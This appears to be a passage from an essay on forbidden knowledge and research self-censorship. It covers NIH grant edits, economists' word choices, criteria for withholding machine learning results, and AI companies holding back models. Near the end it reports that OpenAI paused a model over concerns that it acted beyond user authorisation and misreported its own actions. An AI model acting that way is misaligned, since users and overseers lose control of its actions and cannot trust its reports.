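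In a larger comparison, *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) found 5,461 continuing NIH grants whose 2024 summaries contained at least one term from a list of politically sensitive words. By 2025, 39.7% of those summaries had lost every such term, compared with 0.08% the previous year.

The change is enormous, but much of it was not self-censorship. In March 2025 the NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support DEI activities before releasing the money. This was a formal constraint, whereas the project officers in Kempner's study had only given advice. The public record does not show who made each edit, so nobody can tell how many scientists would have made the changes unprompted. Universities have also begun to treat such editing as routine administration. *GrantCheck*, for example, describes an AI tool for checking grant language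 against the new requirements.

Xie and colleagues also looked at whether the edits were cosmetic, as most of Kempner's respondents had said of theirs. Two reviewers compared the old and new versions of 150 summaries that had lost every listed term. Both thought some of the stated research had disappeared or changed in 70 cases, and neither did in 68. Deleting the name of a study population could count as a change. In another sample of 70 grants whose descriptions no longer included the name of a racial or ethnic group, 49 also had changes in the description of the project's aims or design concerning that group. These are changes in descriptions, and the research itself may not have changed. Clinical trials linked to grants that had dropped a population's name ended early slightly more often than trials linked to unchanged grants (4.5% against 2.5%), but the numbers were too small to establish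 a difference.

The study strongly supports Kempner's warning about lost evidence. The NIH's software sorts grants into spending categories by their text. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it. Only 15.7% stayed if their summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although these projects kept their funding. Readers of the NIH's totals would see a decline in minority health research but could not tell how much of it was real.

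Rewording a grant proposal may also fail to protect the research. After January 20, 2025, the NIH terminated 46.7% of grants that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8% of all grants, though it may since have reinstated most of them. The number of listed words in the grants did not explain the gap, so deleting a few would probably not have saved these projects.

### Adding a comparison group

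Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, had the comparison that Kempner lacked. They collected 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Early in 2025 newspapers published lists of words that federal agencies were flagging in grant documents. The lists did not apply to working papers, but economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money had more reason to worry about them. The researchers therefore compared papers from universities above and below the median for federal dependence:

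effect = (D₂ − D₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

D is the share of papers from the more dependent universities that used flagged words in discussing gender, race or the environment, and L is the same share for the less dependent universities. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the start of 2025. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

The effect was −2.7 percentage points (p = 0.025). About 11% of all papers in the collection used flagged words in this way. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2025. The estimate changed little when the researchers left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, so lost grants or grant conditions are unlikely to be the main explanation. Pressure from university administrators remains a possible explanation, although universities' documented changes to their diversity policies did not account for the decline.

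This is the best evidence so far that political pressure changes what researchers write where no rule requires it, but it is weaker on individual behavior. When Rohner and colleagues classified economists by their own university and compared each one's papers before and after, the estimate shrank to −1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

They also tried to determine whether economists had changed their subjects or only their wording. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, but neither half was statistically significant alone. For the environment, they could measure topics independently of the flagged words, and economists at the more dependent universities seem to have dropped the words but kept the topic, much as Kempner's respondent did with "women at risk". For gender and race, the flagged words include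 so much of the ordinary vocabulary that they could not tell whether economists had changed their wording or their subject.

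## What can the findings tell AI researchers who consider holding work back?

The scientists in Kempner's studies mostly held back because of how other people would react. An AI researcher may instead hold back because the program might work as intended and somebody might use it to hurt people. Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) brought Kempner's term into the debate about such misuse.

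Hagendorff took the definition from the 2011 paper but widened it to cover knowledge too sensitive, dangerous or taboo "to be produced or shared". Kempner's respondents described studies that nobody ran, so there were no results to share. Adding "or shared" extends the definition to programs and findings that already exist and that their makers could keep from the public, which are mostly what Hagendorff discusses.

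Hagendorff also asks what machine learning researchers ought to withhold. Kempner and colleagues studied how scientists come to treat a question as off limits, so their interviews can't settle that. Hagendorff cites them only on a narrower point, that most researchers don't want journal editors to reject papers for offending social norms. He argues that editors could still reject papers on security grounds. Nothing in the interviews contradicts him, since none of the four closing statements was about rejecting a paper because its results are dangerous.

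### What to withhold, and how much of it

In 2019 people worried about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four stages between February and November for fear that it would be used to produce cheap disinformation. Hagendorff's examples are therefore old, but his criteria don't depend on them. He proposes that researchers ask how much harm a result could do, how soon, how easily people could get hold of it, how much skill they would need, and whether anybody would notice the misuse. His other questions include whether the harm would be permanent and whether anyone could trace its source.

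Hagendorff's criteria don't work as a scoring system. He grades each one from low to high, but "high" sometimes means more danger (magnitude of harm) and sometimes less (skill needed). He seems to have swapped the two ends for ease of access, because he puts commercially available technology under "low" and classified knowledge under "high". The criteria have no weights or threshold, and none of them covers the benefits of publishing. Two reviewers could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to publish, so the criteria are more useful as a checklist.

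His scale of disclosure is more practical. It has eight grades: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (a program outline that a computer cannot run), a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code and a ready-made product. Each step towards the finished product reduces the skill needed to misuse the work. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published only pseudocode to avoid harming online poker. John Leuner, who repeated a study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, kept the source of his data secret.

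A programmer can report that something is possible without releasing the tool that does it. Most of Kempner's respondents did not have that option. A sociologist who is nervous about a finding on race, for example, has no separate tool to hold back, only the finding itself. Even in machine learning, withholding the tool may not be enough, because the idea alone may lead someone else to start working on it.

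Senent and Bueso (2022), in *The Banality of (Automated) Evil*, apply the concept of forbidden knowledge to pornographic deepfakes, the original sexual orientation study and Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns. They would restrict large collections of social data and ready-to-use code, following the model of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which limited the production of enriched uranium.

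Code is harder to restrict than uranium, and restrictions are most likely to work before the code is first released. Uranium is hard to enrich and inspectors can measure it, whereas anybody can copy a file at almost no cost, as Hagendorff stresses. By 2017 the code for swapping faces in videos was in a public repository. The developers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into nudes, stopped selling it soon after its release, but it remained available on other websites.

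Senent and Bueso also say that nobody should have attempted the sexual orientation study, partly because it was bad science. The program seems to have picked up stereotypes about makeup, facial hair and baseball caps, and the researchers drew conclusions about biology from them. But other scientists could make that criticism because the study had been published. Several people interviewed by Kempner and colleagues defended the publication of *The Bell Curve* on similar grounds, saying that it let others criticise and correct the work. This is a good reason to publish a doubtful claim but a poor reason to release a harmful tool, because a tool still works after people have criticised it.

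### Would somebody else publish it anyway?

Researchers often object that if they don't do something, someone else will. Hagendorff replies that moral behavior is contagious, so others may copy a researcher who holds back. He also points out that although a rival might make the same discovery, nobody can be sure of it.

The likelihood can be put into a simple calculation. Suppose that publishing would do harm H and good B, measured in the same units. Let q be the probability that somebody else publishes the same thing anyway, and c the cost to the researcher of holding back, for example in lost reputation. Holding back is worthwhile if

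(1 − q)(H − B) > c

A high q reduces the harm prevented and the good lost in the same proportion, so it can't make a harmful publication beneficial. At most, it can make the benefit of holding back too small to justify the burden.

Suppose that nine other groups could make the discovery and that each would independently hold it back with probability r. The probability that all nine hold it back, 1 − q, is then r⁹. If H − B is 20 and c is 5, holding back is worthwhile when r is 0.9, which makes (H − B)r⁹ about 7.7, but not when r is 0.8, which makes it about 2.7. Because this modest change in r reverses the answer, the decision depends heavily on whether one group's restraint makes others more likely to hold back.

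Hagendorff's evidence for that includes research on solar panels and sustainable diets, and it may not apply to competing laboratories. A household loses nothing when it copies a neighbour's solar panels, but a company that copies a rival's restraint may lose customers to a third company that doesn't. Academics also compete to publish. Senent and Bueso want universities to stop treating the number of publications as a measure of prestige, which would lower c.

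The formula leaves out time. If rivals are a year behind, holding back gives everybody else a year to prepare, which may be worthwhile even when q is close to 1. The formula also assumes that a rival would release the same thing in the same way. If the rival would be more careless, a cautious early release could do less harm than holding the work back.

### Who should decide, and by what means?

Hagendorff names a likely side effect for each way of controlling dangerous results:

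| Control | Possible side effect |
|---|---|
| Legal regulation | Stifles innovation and restricts scientific freedom |
| Compulsory registration or reporting | Some research becomes secret |
| Export controls | Black markets |
| Security guidelines | Nobody puts them into practice |
| Self-governance by organisations | Some relevant organisations stay out |
| International standards | Too abstract for particular cases |
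| Risk assessment before publication | Scientists play down risks in order to publish |
| Codes of conduct | A fig leaf against criticism |
| Sharing information with partners | Partners abuse the confidence |
| Teaching people about risks | Malicious people learn too |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Whistleblowers suffer reprisals |
| Transparency | Gives people ideas for misuse |
| Access only through a central provider | A few organisations gain power |

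Legal bans face the most objections. Legislators have to define what they are banning, and they can get the definition badly wrong. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, bills in five American states defined human cloning in a way that missed the technique used to make Dolly but seemed to outlaw identical twins. Researchers can also move to a country that permits the work. And laws are slow to change. In 1958 Congress prohibited food additives found to cause cancer in animals, and it did not update the rule until 1996, decades after scientists knew it was unworkable. Such delays could be a bigger problem for AI, which changes much faster than food chemistry.

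These are reasons to prefer codes, publication limits and other flexible measures to criminal law. Another objection, which applies to voluntary restraint as well as to law, is that nobody can predict what a line of research will lead to, and a defender may need the same work that would help an attacker.

Voluntary restraint also does not settle who decides. Senent and Bueso follow the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who treated forbidden knowledge as a question of where science should go as well as where it should not. Funders, universities and companies make that choice all the time, usually without forbidding anything. Kempner and colleagues cite Johnson's point that no all-knowing authority can tell people which knowledge is off limits. Whoever decides will have incomplete information and, often, something to gain. Many of the 41 respondents wanted scientists to decide, but scientists have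 careers to protect. Hagendorff also warns that an organisation may withhold a result as a marketing strategy.

Journals are one possible check. In 2003, after *Science* published a method for synthesising poliovirus, 17 leading journals accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that the harm of publishing outweighs the benefit. Editors have less power in machine learning because researchers can post papers online without review and companies don't have to submit papers at all.

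Scientists can also agree to stop together, as they did in the Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA. Kempner and colleagues say that such a pause also reassures the public and keeps regulators away, a point they take from earlier writing rather than from their interviews. A moratorium with these benefits can still be sincere, but because of them, announcing one is weak evidence of why people paused.

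### How far the interviews apply to AI

Kempner interviewed one computer scientist and nobody who worked for a company. The findings therefore apply to AI researchers only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some respects than in others.

AI researchers probably have unwritten limits on what they study, since respondents in fields as different as microbiology and sociology described such limits. They should also learn what to avoid from colleagues who got into trouble, as respondents did, because this requires only that people tell stories and draw conclusions from them.

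In some fields, however, informal pressure may push researchers to publish. Hagendorff cites an article in which mathematicians were asked whether they would publish an algorithm that could break encryption. They typically answered that they would post it immediately, as was their right. In a field with that attitude, a researcher whose colleagues mocked a cautious release might be less cautious the next time.

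The closest parallel is researchers' dependence on the organizations they study. The industrial psychologists needed companies' permission to question staff, and outsiders often need a developer's permission to test its commercial AI model. Under the central access that Hagendorff discusses, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, limits how much people use it and prohibits certain uses in its terms of service. This makes misuse harder, but it also lets the developer prevent studies that might embarrass it.

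The analogy is weakest on employment. The academics in the study generally made their own decisions, however constrained. When a company refuses to let an employee publish a harmless paper, or releases a model that the employee thinks is dangerous, the employee is not exercising self-censorship or self-restraint.

Commercial secrecy makes it harder to tell why a company withholds research. Kempner and colleagues note that industrial sponsors keep findings as trade secrets and suppress results that could damage earnings. A company that withholds a training method to prevent misuse also keeps it from competitors, so withholding it can serve both safety and profit. Delaying a finished product is better evidence of real concern, because the company gives up sales. That evidence is not conclusive, since a company may also benefit from a reputation for having something too powerful to sell.

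When an academic abandons a question, nobody learns the answer, but a company that withholds a model leaves only outsiders ignorant, because its own staff can still use and study it.

### Telling self-restraint from self-censorship

Some of the scientists Kempner interviewed described self-restraint. Senent and Bueso quote a respondent from the 2005 paper who said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen". That harm is specific, and other microbiologists can judge whether an experiment risks causing it. The drug researchers who decided against studying vouchers for cocaine users were worried about a headline, and apparently nobody outside their group examined the decision.

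The difference suggests some practical questions for an AI researcher. Has the researcher said what harm they fear and how it would happen? Can someone with no stake in the decision check the reasoning? Is there a date or condition for reviewing the decision? Good answers make it harder to present fear of criticism, or a wish to keep a commercial advantage, as caution, though they don't prove that the researcher's motive is pure.

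Describing the harm can be dangerous if it tells an attacker what to try. In that case, the researcher could explain it only to a few trusted people. Hagendorff suggests several levels of confidentiality, from telling people only in person to sharing with a fixed set of partner organisations. He also proposes a state agency for AI that would keep some information classified while educating the public about the risks. Either arrangement is better than a researcher guessing alone, because other people can correct a wrong guess.

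Recent decisions by AI companies have a mixed record on these questions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of a large increase in capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called this unusual.

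"Capabilities" is a vague reason, although the defensive program suggests that cyberattacks were the main fear. Anthropic published detailed safety evaluations, so outsiders could examine part of its reasoning, but they could repeat the tests only if Anthropic gave them access to the model.

Anthropic revisited the limit. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, it announced an expansion of the program to about 150 more organisations and a successor, Mythos 5, which it aimed to make more widely available later. Export controls then added a formal constraint to the voluntary one and interrupted access to Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access for some American organisations with the US government's approval.

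*How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 became available to the public in September 2026 and that Anthropic describes it as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. The public version reportedly declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models. If the guide is right, Anthropic had moved within five months from withholding a model to withholding some of its uses. The narrower limit affects ordinary users less, but its value depends on how well the safeguards work.

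OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns, including whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said the company had not publicly explained what those terms meant. Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

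Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought OpenAI was right to withhold it. But Baronchelli added that the company had not released enough information for outsiders to judge how likely the model was to cause harm. Baronchelli also wanted research on these risks to continue while deployment slowed. Holding back a product does not require researchers to stop studying its risks.

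Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change follows, and called for government-led regulation. Kempner and colleagues wrote something similar about moratoria. The halt is consistent with both readings, since OpenAI might have stopped because the model was unsafe, to reassure the public, or both.

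By November, people were debating whether to build some models at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some people in these debates wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

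Kempner's respondents worried that outsiders would stop their work, whereas these employees had almost the opposite fear, that executives would put profit first and let dangerous work go ahead. Because the sources are anonymous and chose to talk to a reporter, the article shows that the dispute exists but not how many employees hold each view.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, to improve security. That delay is closer than the other cases to forbidden knowledge in Kempner's original sense, because for a time the company chose not to make the model at all. Using a model only internally would be a weaker form of restraint. The company would still run whatever risk the model poses inside its own systems, and outside researchers could not test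 the model to check the company's judgement.
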